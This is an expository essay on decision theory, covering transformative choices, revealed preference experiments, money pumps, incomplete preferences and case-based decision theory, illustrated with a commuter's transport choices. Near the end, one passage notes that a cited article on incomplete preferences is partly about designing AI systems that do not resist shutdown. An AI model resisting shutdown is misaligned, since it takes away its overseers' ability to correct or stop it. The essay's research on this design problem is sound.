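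Testimony doesn't need to settle the matter, however, if the woman can treat her own utilities as uncertain. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew developed this reply. Suppose she thinks there is a 60% chance that parenthood would be worth 9 to her and a 40% chance that it would be worth 1, and she knows that remaining childless is worth 5. Parenthood has an expected utility of 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 1 = 5.8, so she should choose it. The commuter reasoned in the same way about whether to try the ferry. Both can decide without imagining the experience, as long as they know how good it could be and how likely each possibility is.

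This reply seems to answer the argument as a point about decision theory, provided that the evidence supports some probabilities. Paul still objects that a woman who decides from statistics about people like her is choosing inauthentically, as she would for a stranger, when the decision ought to express her own sense of what she wants. Paul suggests that she should instead ask whether she wants to discover what the new life is like and who she will become. But she would also discover these things by going to prison, so she presumably also needs some idea of whether what she discovers will be good.

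Uncertainty about utilities doesn't solve the problem of changing values, because the woman could know exactly how her values will change and still not know which to use. Pettigrew takes this up in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019). He treats a person's past, present and future selves somewhat like the members of a group and gives each option a weighted average of their utilities. The future self who counts is the one that the option would produce. Here is an invented example:

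| | Past self | Present self | Resulting future self |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have a child | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| Remain childless | 8 | 6 | 7 |

With weights of 0.2 for the past self, 0.4 for the present self and 0.4 for the future self, having a child scores 5.6 and remaining childless scores 6.8. If the weights are instead 0, 0.2 and 0.8, having a child scores 8 and remaining childless still scores 6.8, so the decision reverses.

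There are reasons to give each self weight. A past self may have made sacrifices for a project that the present self could abandon, and a future self will have to live with the result. But the woman's current ranking doesn't include these weights, and if she sets them by her present values alone, her present self has more influence than its assigned weight suggests. The method also assumes that a 9 for the future mother represents the same utility as a 9 for the woman now. Economists have long struggled to compare utilities between different people, and the same difficulty arises here between two stages of one life. Counting future selves can also favor options that make people easy to please. If a drug would make her delighted with any life, her future self would give taking it a very high score, even if the idea horrifies her now.

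## How much stability maximisation needs

A woman deciding whether to have a child may expect her values to change, but she can still take the option that ranks highest for her today. Whether that is enough depends on what the ordering is for. One can ask four things of an agent, each harder to satisfy than the one above it:

| Demand | What it requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A best option in this one choice | Some available option is at least as good as every other | How she chooses on any other occasion |
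| Consistent choices across menus | One ordering fits her choices from all the menus | How long the ordering lasts and where it came from |
| Consistent choices over time | The ordering persists, or she can plan for its changes | Whether she had it before her first choice |
| A ranking that exists before the question | She already has an ordering that covers these options | Whether the ordering is a sensible one |

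### One choice at a time

Suppose the commuter prefers the tram to cycling, the bus and walking, but also prefers cycling to the bus, the bus to walking, and walking to cycling. The tram is still her best option. If it breaks down, she has no best option, because whichever of the other three she picks, she prefers one of the others.

For every finite menu to contain a best option, an agent must be able to compare any two options, and her strict preferences must never form a cycle. Her preferences don't have to be fully transitive. Suppose a coffee drinker prefers less sugar but notices only differences of more than 500 grains. She is indifferent between 0 and 400 grains and between 400 and 800, yet prefers 0 to 800. Her indifference isn't transitive, but on any tray of coffees, the least sweet cup is at least as good to her as every other.

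None of this requires stability. An agent could wake up with a new ordering every morning and take the best available option every day.

### Consistency across menus

Paul Samuelson's theory of revealed preference, which dates from 1938, starts from what people choose rather than what they feel. Its basic condition, the weak axiom of revealed preference, says that if an agent chooses A when B is available, she never chooses B when A is available. Suppose the commuter can take the tram, the bus or the bicycle on Monday and takes the tram. On Tuesday the bicycle has a puncture and she takes the bus, though the tram is running. She has violated the axiom. If she had cycled on Monday, taking the bus on Tuesday would have been fine. (An agent who is indifferent might break a tie differently on the two days, so a fuller version of the axiom allows for ties.)

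The coffee drinker can fail this condition even if she always takes a best cup. Given only the cups with 400 and 800 grains, she finds either acceptable. When the unsweetened cup is added, she still finds 400 grains acceptable but not 800. No complete and transitive ordering ranks the two cups equally on one tray and unequally on the other, so her choices fail even the version of the condition that allows ties.

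Economists often apply such tests to spending. Suppose the commuter has £12 a week for ferry and bus rides, and more rides are always better. In the first week, a ferry ride costs £1 and a bus ride £2, and she buys two ferry rides and five bus rides. In the second week, the prices are swapped, and she buys five ferry rides and two bus rides. Each week, she could have bought the other week's bundle for £9 and spent the remaining £3 on more rides, so no single ordering fits both choices.

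The generalised axiom extends this to chains of choices. If a series of choices implies that she ranks A at least as high as B, she must never choose B when A would have cost less. Sidney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite set of choices from budgets satisfies this axiom if and only if some well-behaved utility function fits them all. He also devised an index of how far people fall short, which is the fraction of their budgets that remains after shrinking them in the calculation just enough to remove the contradictions. The commuter scores 9/12, or 0.75. Choi, Fisman and colleagues, in *Revealing Preferences Graphically*, interpret the gap between the score and 1 as the largest share of her wealth she could be wasting through inconsistency.

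### Fifty budgets in one sitting

Choi, Fisman and colleagues (2007), in *Consistency and Heterogeneity of Individual Behavior under Uncertainty*, gave 93 students and staff at Berkeley fifty such problems each. In every round, participants divided a budget between two accounts whose prices varied. The computer picked one account at random and paid out only the tokens in that account. Holding equal amounts in both accounts guaranteed a fixed payoff, while putting everything into the cheaper one was a gamble. Participants received their winnings from one round, about $19 on average.

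Most people came close to perfect consistency, and only nine scored below 0.80. There is no natural cut-off for "close enough", so the researchers also simulated 25,000 people who picked points on the budget lines at random. Their average score was 0.60. The number of choices makes a great difference to how easily such people pass:

| Choices per simulated person | Perfectly consistent | Score above 0.95 | Score above 0.90 |
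|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.2% | 37.3% | 50.6% |
| 25 | 4.3% | 14.3% | 28.9% |
| 50 | 0% | 0% | 0.05% |

With ten choices, half of the purely random choosers would look fairly rational, and many earlier experiments had collected only about ten. With fifty choices, chance can't explain the high scores.

The orderings that fitted people's choices varied widely and often differed from the textbook one. One participant held nearly equal amounts in both accounts whatever the prices. Another did so when the prices were similar but put everything into the cheaper account when the prices were far apart, as if he were extremely cautious in some rounds and indifferent to risk in others. Over half of the participants showed a significant extra dislike of disappointing outcomes, which expected utility theory doesn't allow for. So people can choose consistently with some ordering without maximising expected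 utility.

In 2014, Choi and others suggested that some of the variation in consistency reflects decision-making ability, since consistency was related to scores on a short test of reflective thinking.

The session lasted about an hour and a half, and everyone gave the same kind of response to the same kind of picture. As Hammond (2012) points out, a laboratory can largely rule out changes of taste. That allows a clean test across menus, but a high score is weak evidence of what the same people would do next month, or if they had to name prices. The supermarket shoppers whose preferences between meat and vegetables shifted with the seasons might well have scored highly on any single afternoon.

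### Orderings that come from somewhere else

Some evidence that seems to show a preference ordering can arise without one, as Becker pointed out about shoppers who choose at random. Suppose a shopper has £12 and spends a random share of it on ferry rides, with every share equally likely. She spends £6 on average, which buys three rides at £2 each or two at £3. Her average demand falls as the price rises, even though she has no preferences between ferry rides and anything else.

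A long series of individual choices would expose her because she would contradict herself, but it would not expose someone who makes up an ordering at the start and sticks to it. For example, a participant in the Berkeley experiment could toss a coin before the first round. If it lands heads, she will always hold equal numbers of tokens in the two accounts, and if it lands tails, she will always spend equal amounts on them. Each rule maximises a valid utility function, so her fifty choices would score 1 either way, even though a coin toss determined which rule she followed.

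This can happen with real people who toss no coins. The shopper Ariely and colleagues describe, who gives an arbitrary first answer and then stays consistent with it, would pass just as easily, at least until she forgot that answer.

Such a first choice may set a precedent only for similar experiences. If paying $25 for wine set a precedent for pleasures in general, most adults would have bought enough things by now to have steady prices for almost any experience. Ariely and colleagues raise this possibility, but their results with the unpleasant sound count against it, because an anchor still moved the prices of students who had years of shopping behind them. An ordering built from precedents may therefore be reliable among wines but no help in valuing the ferry's rocking.

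For prediction, it may not matter where the ordering came from, provided that it lasts. The economist Hal Varian developed a method for working out what a person's past choices imply about a bundle they have not yet been observed choosing. In the first week, the commuter bought two ferry rides and five bus rides. She could have had four ferry rides and three bus rides for £10, so she ranks that bundle lower. She must rank three ferry rides and five bus rides higher, since that is the old bundle with a ride added. But one ferry ride and eight bus rides would have cost £17, more than she spent, so her choice doesn't show where she ranks that bundle. More choices narrow the bounds on where a new bundle could rank, and Choi and colleagues show that these bounds can be reasonably precise when the new bundle lies within the range of the old ones.

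Justification is more demanding. Johanna Thoma, in her handbook chapter *Decision Theory*, distinguishes using the theory to guide one's own decisions from using it to judge, predict or interpret someone else's. An observer can interpret the commuter's choices by fitting an ordering to them afterwards, but the commuter can't consult an ordering that will be derived from the choice she is about to make. If she says that she took the tram because comfort matters more to her than speed, she must have had that priority before she chose, or at least have formed it for some reason other than the choice.

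### Turning a reversal into a money pump

The usual reason for wanting a stable ordering, and not just a best option today, is that an agent without one can lose money for nothing. This can happen through a money pump, a series of trades, each acceptable to her, that leaves her worse off for certain.

Preference reversals seem to provide one. Suppose a woman holds the $ bet, which has a small chance of a large prize. She prefers the P bet, which is nearly certain to pay a little, but she prices it at $3 and the $ bet at $5.

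1. A trader offers to swap her $ bet for the P bet, and she accepts.
2. He offers $3 for the P bet, and she sells it.
3. He offers her the $ bet for $5, and she buys it.

She has the same bet as before and is $2 poorer. Ten rounds cost her $20.

She won't necessarily make all of these trades. The last step works only if the most she would pay for the $ bet exceeds the least she would take for the P bet. Her selling prices of $5 and $3 don't guarantee this, because people generally ask for more as sellers than they offer as buyers. The trader also relies on her acting on her stated prices. If she has overpriced the $ bet, as happens in most reversals, and he asks whether she would rather have the $5 or the bet, she would keep the $5 and the pump would stop at its third step.

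Still, people can accept such trades. Lichtenstein and Slovic report an interview in which Lichtenstein tried them on a student who refused to revise his answers. The student agreed that he should be willing to pay 550 points for the riskier bet, since that was his price for it. He then swapped it for the safer bet, sold that for 401 points, and saw at once that he had lost 149. He conceded that his answers were inconsistent and said he might change something, but he couldn't find an answer he wanted to change. To avoid the loss, he would have had to price the riskier bet at 399 points or less, and he said it was worth more to him than that. He wouldn't have been happier playing the riskier bet instead of the safer one, either.

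Trading at inconsistent rates can leave someone worse off even when no gambles are involved. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, a 2017 essay for the website Arbital, describes Alice, who has eight apples and an orange. She trades eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, and another orange for three apples. She ends up with five apples and one orange, three apples fewer than she started with, because she gave four apples for each orange she acquired and got only two or three for each one she traded away.

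### What people learn from losing

Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien (1985), in *Preference reversal and arbitrage*, brought this kind of trading into research on reversals, and Chu and Chu (1990) extended it in *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*. According to Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007), in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, Chu and Chu made participants whose choices and prices conflicted carry out the losing trades. When participants repeated the same task, they quickly learnt to give answers that nobody could exploit. More interestingly, they also avoided reversals in new tasks of the same type.

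Loomes and colleagues describe two follow-ups. In 2003 Cherry, Crocker and Shogren found that the lesson carried over to hypothetical lotteries with outcomes such as seeing a grizzly bear, where no one could lose money. People mainly changed their behaviour by putting lower prices on the $ bets. In 2007 Cherry and Shogren found the same effects when they only explained money pumps with made-up examples. People then also gave lower prices for other lotteries with a small chance of winning.

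The explanation worked as well as the loss, which suggests that people respond to seeing the problem and not only to being punished for it. People might have lowered their prices for $ bets because the earlier prices were mistakes, or because they had learnt that high prices for long shots get them into trouble. The experiments show that people can make their answers agree, but not whether those answers now match a preference they already had.

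In *Preference Reversals*, Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz reanalysed existing experiments and found more support for stable preferences. Payments that reward truthful answers brought choices and prices into better agreement, even though they had seemed to make little difference to the overall rate of reversals. With such payments, a model of stable preferences with random errors fitted the data as well as any model could, whereas a model of this type had failed to fit the results of Lichtenstein and Slovic's first experiments. It is therefore credible that many paid participants had a settled preference between the bets and reported it carelessly, although a good fit to the pooled answers can't establish that for any one person.

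Outside the laboratory, few people meet a money pump. As Loomes and colleagues note, transparent ones are mostly confidence tricks, and people protect themselves with simple habits such as ignoring unsolicited offers at the door. Ordinary markets apply a gentler pressure, and Loomes and colleagues work out which mistakes it can correct. Suppose a ferry ticket is really worth £5 to the commuter and she bids for one in an auction where her own bid doesn't set the price:

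| Her bid | Market price | Result | Does the mistake cost her anything? |
|---|---|---|---|
| £8 | £6 | She buys | Yes, £1 |
| £8 | £4 | She buys | No |
| £3 | £4 | She doesn't buy | Yes, a gain of £1 that she missed |
| £3 | £7 | She doesn't buy | No |

A wrong bid costs her something only when the price falls between her bid and the ticket's true value to her. Many wrong bids can therefore persist however often the auction is repeated. The reasoning also assumes that the ticket is already worth £5 to her. If she has no value for the ticket until she bids, there is no prior value for the market to correct her bids towards. In the experiment by Loomes and colleagues, reversals did not fade as the markets repeated.

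### Foresight

The argument that exploitation *ought* to force people towards a stable ordering depends on how far ahead they look, not on how often they are exploited. Suppose the commuter prefers a bicycle pass to a bus pass, a bus pass to a ferry pass, and a ferry pass to a bicycle pass. She has the ferry pass. A trader offers her the bus pass for a penny, then the bicycle pass for another, then the ferry pass for a third. If she takes each offer as it comes, she ends up with her original pass and threepence less.

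*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a textbook on decision theory, explains why this fails against someone who knows which offers are coming. She can see that she would accept the last offer, so taking the bicycle pass would mean ending up with the ferry pass again. Because she prefers the bus pass to the ferry pass, she pays one penny for the bus pass and then stops trading, with a pass she likes better than the one she started with.

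The textbook then describes a pump that works because of her foresight. This time she starts with the bicycle pass. The trader will offer to swap it for the bus pass and, if she refuses, for the ferry pass. Both swaps are free, but she can pay him a penny now to withdraw both offers. Reasoning backwards, she sees that she would accept the ferry pass at the last offer. Refusing the bus pass would therefore leave her with the ferry pass, which she likes less than the bus pass, so she would take the bus pass. But she would rather pay a penny and keep the bicycle pass than have the bus pass, so she pays, although she could have kept the bicycle pass for nothing by refusing both swaps.

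The philosopher Edward McClennen's answer was resolute choice. A resolute agent adopts the plan that looks best overall and carries it out, even if she later prefers to depart from it. The commuter plans to refuse both swaps, refuses them, and keeps her penny. But when the trader offers the ferry pass, she prefers it to the bicycle pass, and her situation is the same as that of someone who never made a plan. Gustafsson (2022) argues against resolute choice in *Money-Pump Arguments*. If resolute choice is rational, though, an agent can avoid the loss by keeping her plans stable, even though her preferences still form a cycle.

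When preferences change over time, foresight is often enough for maximisation. Suppose the commuter would sell a ferry ticket for £3 on Monday but knows that on Tuesday she will pay £5 to have it back. She should keep the ticket, because selling it and buying it back would lose her £2. She needs an accurate forecast of Tuesday's preference, but her preference doesn't have to stay the same.

Not every round trip is a loss, either. Suppose she pays £5 each October to exchange a bicycle pass for a bus pass, and £5 each April to change back. Each year she ends up £10 poorer with the pass she started with, but she has spent the winter on the bus and the summer on the bicycle, as she wanted. A trader is money-pumped only if nothing worthwhile happens between the trades that bring her back to the start, and the shifts in taste that people notice in their own lives are usually slow enough for something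 worthwhile to happen in between.

### Refusing to trade

An agent could also just stop trading. *Money pumping*, a post on the axioms behind such arguments, distinguishes strong pumps, which return the victim to exactly the same position and can be repeated immediately, from weak ones, which take her money only once in each situation. The trades with the two bets form a strong pump, but it keeps working only if the victim doesn't notice, and the student noticed after one round.

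This is good practical protection against one trader in a single sitting. It helps less if different people make the offers over several years, because she wants to accept each one. To be safe, she would need a general rule, such as never buying something back for more than she sold it for. This rule stops the pump, but at some point it requires her to turn down a trade that she prefers, and it makes her choice depend on what she used to own. She avoids exploitation because she stops maximising at that point, and her preferences are still circular.

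### Redescribing the options

Redescribing the options made Erna's choices at the fruit bowl consistent, and it can also remove the circle. If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, we can call the first A "A when the alternative is B" and the second "A when the alternative is C". She then ranks four different things, with no circle. Thoma describes a related worry that if outcomes include every detail of their history, none occurs twice, so no series of choices could reveal a circle.

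Some redescriptions are clearly right. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* discusses the economist Mark Machina's example of a mother who has one treat and two children, Abbie and Ben. She would rather toss a coin for the treat than give it directly to either child. If the only outcomes are "Abbie gets it" and "Ben gets it", no utilities fit her preferences. But the mother cares about fairness, so Abbie winning the treat in a fair toss and Abbie simply being given it should count as different outcomes.

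The woman who bought back her $ bet could use the same defence and say that a bet she has recovered differs from one she never sold. John Broome's solution is to add rational requirements of indifference. If it would be irrational to prefer one outcome to another, the two count as the same even if their descriptions differ, and her preferences are circular again. This seems the best way to keep transitivity from becoming empty, but it requires a judgement about which differences it is reasonable to care about, and neither completeness nor transitivity can settle that. Anyone who thinks the mother rational and the gambler foolish is already relying on a view about fairness and bets.

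### Which ordering she would settle on

Suppose the pressure works and the commuter gives up her circular preferences among the three passes. She could rank them in six ways without ties, or thirteen if ties are allowed, and all thirteen would protect her equally well. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* accepts this in an example about pizza toppings and claims only that some consistent ordering would be better than paying to go round in circles. The essay, part of an online debate that is partly about artificial agents, suggests that a machine that never visibly wasted anything would look to people as if it had a coherent ordering.

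One can even ask why the lost pennies should count against the trades, when each trade was an improvement by her own standards. The answer is that she began and ended with the same pass, and the only difference between the two positions is money, of which she prefers more. That is a reason to give up at least one of her three preferences. It doesn't say which. If she changes as little as possible, she can reverse any one of them:

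- Reversing her preference for the ferry over the bicycle gives bicycle, bus, ferry.
- Reversing her preference for the bicycle over the bus gives bus, ferry, bicycle.
- Reversing her preference for the bus over the ferry gives ferry, bicycle, bus.

Each pass comes first in one of these rankings and last in another. If she regrets her most recent trade, the order of the trader's offers determines which ranking she ends up with, so a different trader could have left her with a different favourite.

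People who reverse their preferences between bets can repair the inconsistency in a similar range of ways. They can lower the price of the $ bet, raise the price of the P bet, or start choosing the $ bet. The participants whom Cherry and his colleagues taught mainly lowered the price of the $ bet, so the pressure may lead most people to the same repair in a familiar type of task. Lichtenstein's student considered lowering his price and changing his choice, and found that neither would reflect what he thought. If he had given way, he would have had a consistent ordering from then on that predicted his next choice between those bets quite well, but that ordering would not have been his reason for the first choice.

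## Choosing when the ordering has gaps

To make his answers consistent, Lichtenstein's student would have had to give up a judgement he still held. Someone who meets a new option can avoid giving up a judgement by leaving the option unranked against some of her old ones and choosing anyway.

Suppose the tram has opened and the commuter knows how fast and comfortable it is, but hasn't decided how much speed matters to her. Any weight on speed from 0.5 to 0.6 seems reasonable, with the rest on comfort. She ranks one option above another only if it scores higher at every weight in that range.

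With the same speed and comfort scores as before, cycling and the tram both beat the bus throughout this range. But the tram beats cycling 5.5 to 5.0 at a weight of 0.5 and loses to it 5.2 to 5.6 at 0.6, so her ordering has a gap between them. In the *Introduction* to a 2025 book on incomplete preferences, the economist Michael Mandler describes gaps that arise this way, when someone finds several orderings reasonable and ranks options only where those orderings all agree.

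### Optimal and maximal options

People sometimes have to choose before they have finished judging. Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, gives this as one reason to separate two standards that coincide when an ordering is complete:

- An option is **optimal** if it is at least as good as every other available option.
- An option is **maximal** if no available option is strictly better.

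In the standard theory, maximising means choosing an optimal option. The commuter doesn't have one, because neither cycling nor the tram is at least as good as the other, and the bus is worse than both. But cycling and the tram are both maximal, so by the weaker standard she may take either but not the bus.

A finite menu always contains a maximal option unless her strict preferences form a cycle. She can start with any option and keep moving to a better one, and without a cycle she must eventually stop. But the weaker standard can permit a great deal. If she can't compare the river ferry with any other option, no option is better than it, so the ferry is maximal however bad it turns out to be.

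### The small-improvement test

Someone who prefers neither of two options may be indifferent between them or have a gap in their ordering. One way to tell is to improve one option slightly and see whether they then prefer it.

Suppose the tram company fits better seats, which raises the tram's comfort score from 7 to 7.5. The commuter prefers the new tram to the old one. If she had been indifferent between the old tram and cycling, transitivity would now make her prefer the new tram to cycling. But the new tram scores 5.75 and 5.4 at the two weights, against 5.0 and 5.6 for cycling, so she still has no preference between them. Her lack of preference between the old tram and cycling was therefore a gap in her ordering, not indifference. The gap would close if the tram's comfort score rose above 8, where it beats cycling at both weights, or fell below 6, where it loses at both.

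The test works only if she notices the improvement and cares about it. A coffee drinker who can't taste one grain of sugar less may be indifferent between the two cups, so we can't tell from her failure to react whether her preferences have gaps.

Treating every gap as a tie would break transitivity, so although it would make all maximal options optimal, the result would not be a preference ordering. The old tram would tie with cycling, and cycling with the new tram, so transitivity would require the two trams to tie, but the new tram is better than the old one.

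Mandler (2009), in *Indifference and incompleteness distinguished by rational trade*, shows that an observer can never distinguish indifference from a gap by watching a single choice, but can by watching a sequence of trades. A sequence of swaps may leave someone worse off if she can't rank the options she swaps, but never if she is indifferent between them. Mandler also thinks that true indifference is rare. When two friends each insist that the other should pick the film because they are "indifferent", probably neither can rank the films, since it would be quite a coincidence if both valued them exactly equally.

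Gaps cause further trouble when chance is involved. Suppose a commuter can't rank a tram pass against a bicycle pass. A coin toss has decided which of two sealed envelopes holds which pass, and someone clips a pound to the left one. The left envelope offers the same chances of the same passes, plus a pound, which seems a decisive reason to take it. Yet whatever the result of the toss, she is choosing between one pass with a pound and the other pass without it, and a pound may be too little to settle that comparison. A rule that permits any gamble certain not to yield a dispreferred outcome would therefore permit her to take the right envelope. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* argues that she must prefer the left one. That seems correct, because she doesn't know which pass is where, so taking the right envelope would give up a pound without improving her chances of getting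 either pass.

### Trading across a gap

The commuter holds a month's tram pass, A. A trader offers to swap it for a bicycle pass, B. She prefers neither, so she may accept. He then offers to swap B for a tram pass valid only on the older carriages, which score 6.5 for comfort. This pass, A−, is worth 5.25 to her at one weight and 5.0 at the other, while the bicycle pass is worth 5.0 and 5.6. She again prefers neither, so she may accept. If she makes both trades, she ends up with A−, which is worse than A at every weight.

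Unlike someone with circular preferences, she never has to make these trades. If she stops at the bicycle pass, the trader has only swapped one pass for another, and Gustafsson accepts that this makes the scheme a poor way to exploit her. And if she knows both offers are coming, she can see that trading won't get her anything she prefers to A and might leave her with A−, so she keeps A.

Gustafsson then designs a pump that uses this caution against her. The trader makes up to four offers for her tram pass and leaves when she accepts one:

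1. a slightly worse tram pass, A−
2. a tram pass that is worse still, A−−
3. the bicycle pass, B
4. a slightly worse bicycle pass, B−

All the tram passes are close enough in value that she can't rank them against either bicycle pass. She reasons backwards from the fourth offer, where she might accept B−. So at the third she would take B, because refusing could leave her with B− and couldn't get her anything she prefers to B. The second offer is then effectively a choice between A−− and B, and she might take either. So she accepts the first offer, because refusing could leave her with A−− and couldn't get her anything she prefers to A−. She ends up with A−, though she could have kept A by refusing everything.

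*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) proposes a rule that blocks both schemes. Among options she can't rank, the agent must not take one that is worse than something she has already turned down. In the first scheme, she gave up A for B, so she refuses A− and keeps the bicycle pass. In the second scheme, she would refuse A−− at the second offer because she had turned down A−, and B− at the fourth because she had turned down B. Refusing the first offer therefore leads to A or B. A is better than A− and B is no worse, so she refuses. The article proves that an agent who plans ahead with a formal version of this rule never follows a plan when she prefers another available one, provided her strict preferences contain no cycles.

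Gustafsson would object that the rule treats a sunk cost as a reason. Once A is gone, he argues, only her preference between the remaining options should guide her. This is persuasive when she has such a preference, and it makes resolute choice hard to defend, because a resolute agent may have to take the option she likes less. But when the ordering has a gap between the remaining options, her preferences don't settle the choice. Considering what she turned down then never makes her choose against her preferences, and it prevents a sure loss. Oddly, though, the rule may require two people with the same preferences and the same pass to respond differently to the same offer because of what each used to own.

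Mandler defends a simpler policy, which he set out in *Incomplete preferences and rational intransitivity of choice* (2005) and develops in *The Rationality of Choice* (2025). The agent keeps what she has unless someone offers her something clearly better, so the commuter keeps A throughout both schemes.

Her choices can still look circular. She won't swap A− for B, or B for A, but she will swap A− for A. An economist who reads each choice as a preference would conclude that she ranks A− over B, B over A, and A over A−. Yet she only swaps for something better, so nobody can use her as a money pump. Mandler suggests that people's well-known reluctance to part with what they own may often be a sensible way of protecting themselves like this, in which case there is no reason to expect it to fade when they think harder.

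The policy has a drawback when options are new. The commuter would never swap her usual route for one she can't yet compare with it, so she would never take the ferry and find out what it is like. The rule about past refusals lets her try the ferry.

### Whether the rule fills the gaps

Someone who follows that rule long enough may begin to act as though she had a complete ordering. At first, the commuter can't rank cycling against any tram with a comfort score between 6 and 8. Once she turns down a tram pass at 7 in favour of cycling, she will also refuse any tram below 7. If the company improves the tram to 7.6 and she turns that down too, she can still choose either way only for trams between 7.6 and 8. Each refusal narrows the gap, and the order of the offers affects where it narrows.

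*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* identifies some limits on this process. If no new options appear, the rule doesn't close any gaps beyond those that avoiding worse plans already settles. If new options do appear, she can still choose either of any two options she can't compare, provided she prefers nothing else to either. So if 7.6 is the best tram anyone has offered, she may still switch between it and cycling.

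A stronger result guarantees that her choice always stays open between some minimum number of options. It assumes that her options fall into separate groups, with every option comparable to everything in its own group and to nothing outside it. The commuter's options don't, because a tram scoring 9 for comfort is comparable with both the old tram and cycling. The assumption fails for any gap that a large enough improvement would close, and most everyday gaps are probably like that.

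A commenter on the article objected that the rule only moves the completion of the agent's preferences to the start, because she picks a plan somehow and then behaves as if she had complete preferences that favour it. The article compares this to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank hay against water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, anyone can predict where it will end up, but it could equally well have gone to the water.

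Which of them is right depends on what the ordering is for. The article is partly about designing AI systems that don't resist shutdown, and for that purpose the commenter reasonably cares about what the system will do. But the resulting ordering can't have been the reason for the first choice, as with the shopper's first price.

### Keeping options open

She may also be able to postpone the choice. Suppose her employer offers her a tram pass, a bicycle pass, or a pass for both. If she already knew which of the first two she would prefer, the combined pass would be worth no more to her than that one. But she expects to settle on a weight within a week and thinks 0.5 and 0.6 equally likely.

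| Pass | If the weight is 0.5 | If the weight is 0.6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tram only | 5.5 | 5.2 | 5.35 |
| Bicycle only | 5.0 | 5.6 | 5.30 |
| Both | 5.5 | 5.6 | 5.55 |

The combined pass is worth more than either single pass because she can choose after making up her mind. In 1979 the economist David Kreps gave the general theory of this preference for flexibility. An agent first chooses a menu and later picks one item from it. Her ranking of menus has to satisfy two conditions besides completeness and transitivity:

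- A menu is at least as good as any smaller menu it contains.
- If adding some items to a menu doesn't improve it, then adding them to a larger menu that contains the first one doesn't improve that either.

Kreps proved that, for a finite set of items, these conditions hold exactly when the agent ranks menus as if she had a list of possible future tastes. The value of menu M is

V(M) = Σₛ max uₛ(x), taken over the items x in M,

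where each s is a possible taste and uₛ is the utility function that goes with it. (In the table, uₛ is half the score at each weight.) An observer can thus infer from her choices of menu that she is allowing for several tastes, although different lists of tastes may fit the same choices. Svetlova and van Elst (2012), in *How Is Non-Knowledge Represented in Economic Theory?*, regard the research on menus as an exciting attempt to represent what people don't know about the future without giving them a list of states in advance.

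However, the theory requires a complete ordering of menus. The commuter may be undecided between the tram and the bicycle, but she must be able to say whether the combined pass is worth an extra ten pounds. Flexibility is also useful only if she expects to be able to compare the two later. If she is just as undecided in a week, she will have paid for a choice she still can't make. According to *On the aversion to incomplete preferences*, people may dislike having options they can't compare, so that adding one to a menu makes the menu worse. Kreps's first condition rules out a menu becoming worse when an option is added.

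### Whether utility theory can guide novel choices

Theorists can reconcile preference reversals with rational choice by allowing incomplete preferences, but Fioretti (2009) argues in *Either, Or* that this greatly limits the theory's scope. A utility function then covers at most some of a person's alternatives, possibly just the simplest and most repetitive ones, so the theory offers no guidance on sufficiently novel problems. He contrasts a gambler at a familiar game, who knows the possible outcomes from the start, with a firm planning for an uncertain future or a person making a fundamental choice about her life. The firm has to work out what the possible outcomes are, and Fioretti wants a decision theory to include that process.

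Defenders of expected utility have several answers. Savage's is that even when nobody knows the objective probabilities, we can assume that people choose as if they had their own probabilities and utilities, and infer these from their choices. This does little to answer Fioretti, because it helps an observer who already has some choices to work from, and his complaint is about the person who has yet to choose. Svetlova and van Elst point out that Savage's theory also presupposes a full list of acts, events and outcomes. The economist George Shackle objected in 1955 that such lists are often incomplete.

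Gustafsson's more helpful defence of completeness treats a preference as a disposition to arrive at a ranking if one were to compare the options. A calculator doesn't store the sum of every pair of numbers, but it can work out any sum when asked. Similarly, the commuter doesn't need to have ranked new options already, as long as she has a method for ranking them. This removes the objection that completeness would overload the mind. But a calculator gives the same total however one enters the numbers, whereas many people rank the same two bets differently when choosing between them than when pricing them. They may have more than one method or, like the commuter with her undecided weight, a method that sometimes gives no answer.

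The defender can borrow Pettigrew's reply about parenthood and have her average over the weights she finds reasonable. At even odds, the tram scores 5.35 and cycling 5.30. This gives her guidance, but cycling wins if she puts the chance of the 0.5 weight below four in nine, and nothing in her earlier choices determines that chance. The average also assumes that a point of score is worth the same to her under both weights.

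Fioretti's conclusion is too strong, because the commuter's incomplete ranking still gives her some guidance by ruling out the bus. His argument works best when she can't compare the new option with anything, or can't say what might happen if she took it.

### Choosing by similar cases

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler designed their 1995 case-based decision theory for problems of that kind. In one of their examples, a couple hiring a nanny can't list everything each candidate might do, let alone assign probabilities, but they may remember how things went with other people they hired.

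In the theory, an agent remembers cases, each made up of a problem q, the act she chose and the result r. When she faces a new problem p, she scores each act a by adding up the utilities of its past results, giving more weight to cases that resemble p:

U(a) = Σ s(p, q) × [u(r) − h]

The sum covers only cases in which she chose a. The similarity s(p, q) is zero or more, and h is her aspiration level, the utility she regards as satisfactory. (Gilboa and Schmeidler set the aspiration level at zero on the utility scale, which is equivalent.) She chooses the act with the highest score.

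Suppose the commuter wakes to a windy morning and remembers four trips:

| Past trip | Similarity to today | Utility of the result |
|---|---|---|
| Cycled, windy | 0.9 | 4 |
| Cycled, calm | 0.4 | 9 |
| Bus, windy | 0.9 | 6 |
| Bus, calm | 0.4 | 6 |

With an aspiration level of 5, cycling scores 0.9 × (−1) + 0.4 × 4 = 0.7, and the bus scores 0.9 × 1 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.3. She has never taken the ferry, so there is nothing to add up and its score is 0. She takes the bus because it has the highest score.

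With an aspiration level of 7, cycling scores −1.9 and the bus −1.3, while the ferry still scores 0, so she now takes the ferry, although she has learnt nothing new about it. In this example she tries the ferry whenever her aspiration level is above 6, because neither of the acts she knows is then good enough. She can therefore use the theory to decide about an option that her old ranking doesn't cover, without assigning a utility to the ferry's rocking or a probability to its running aground.

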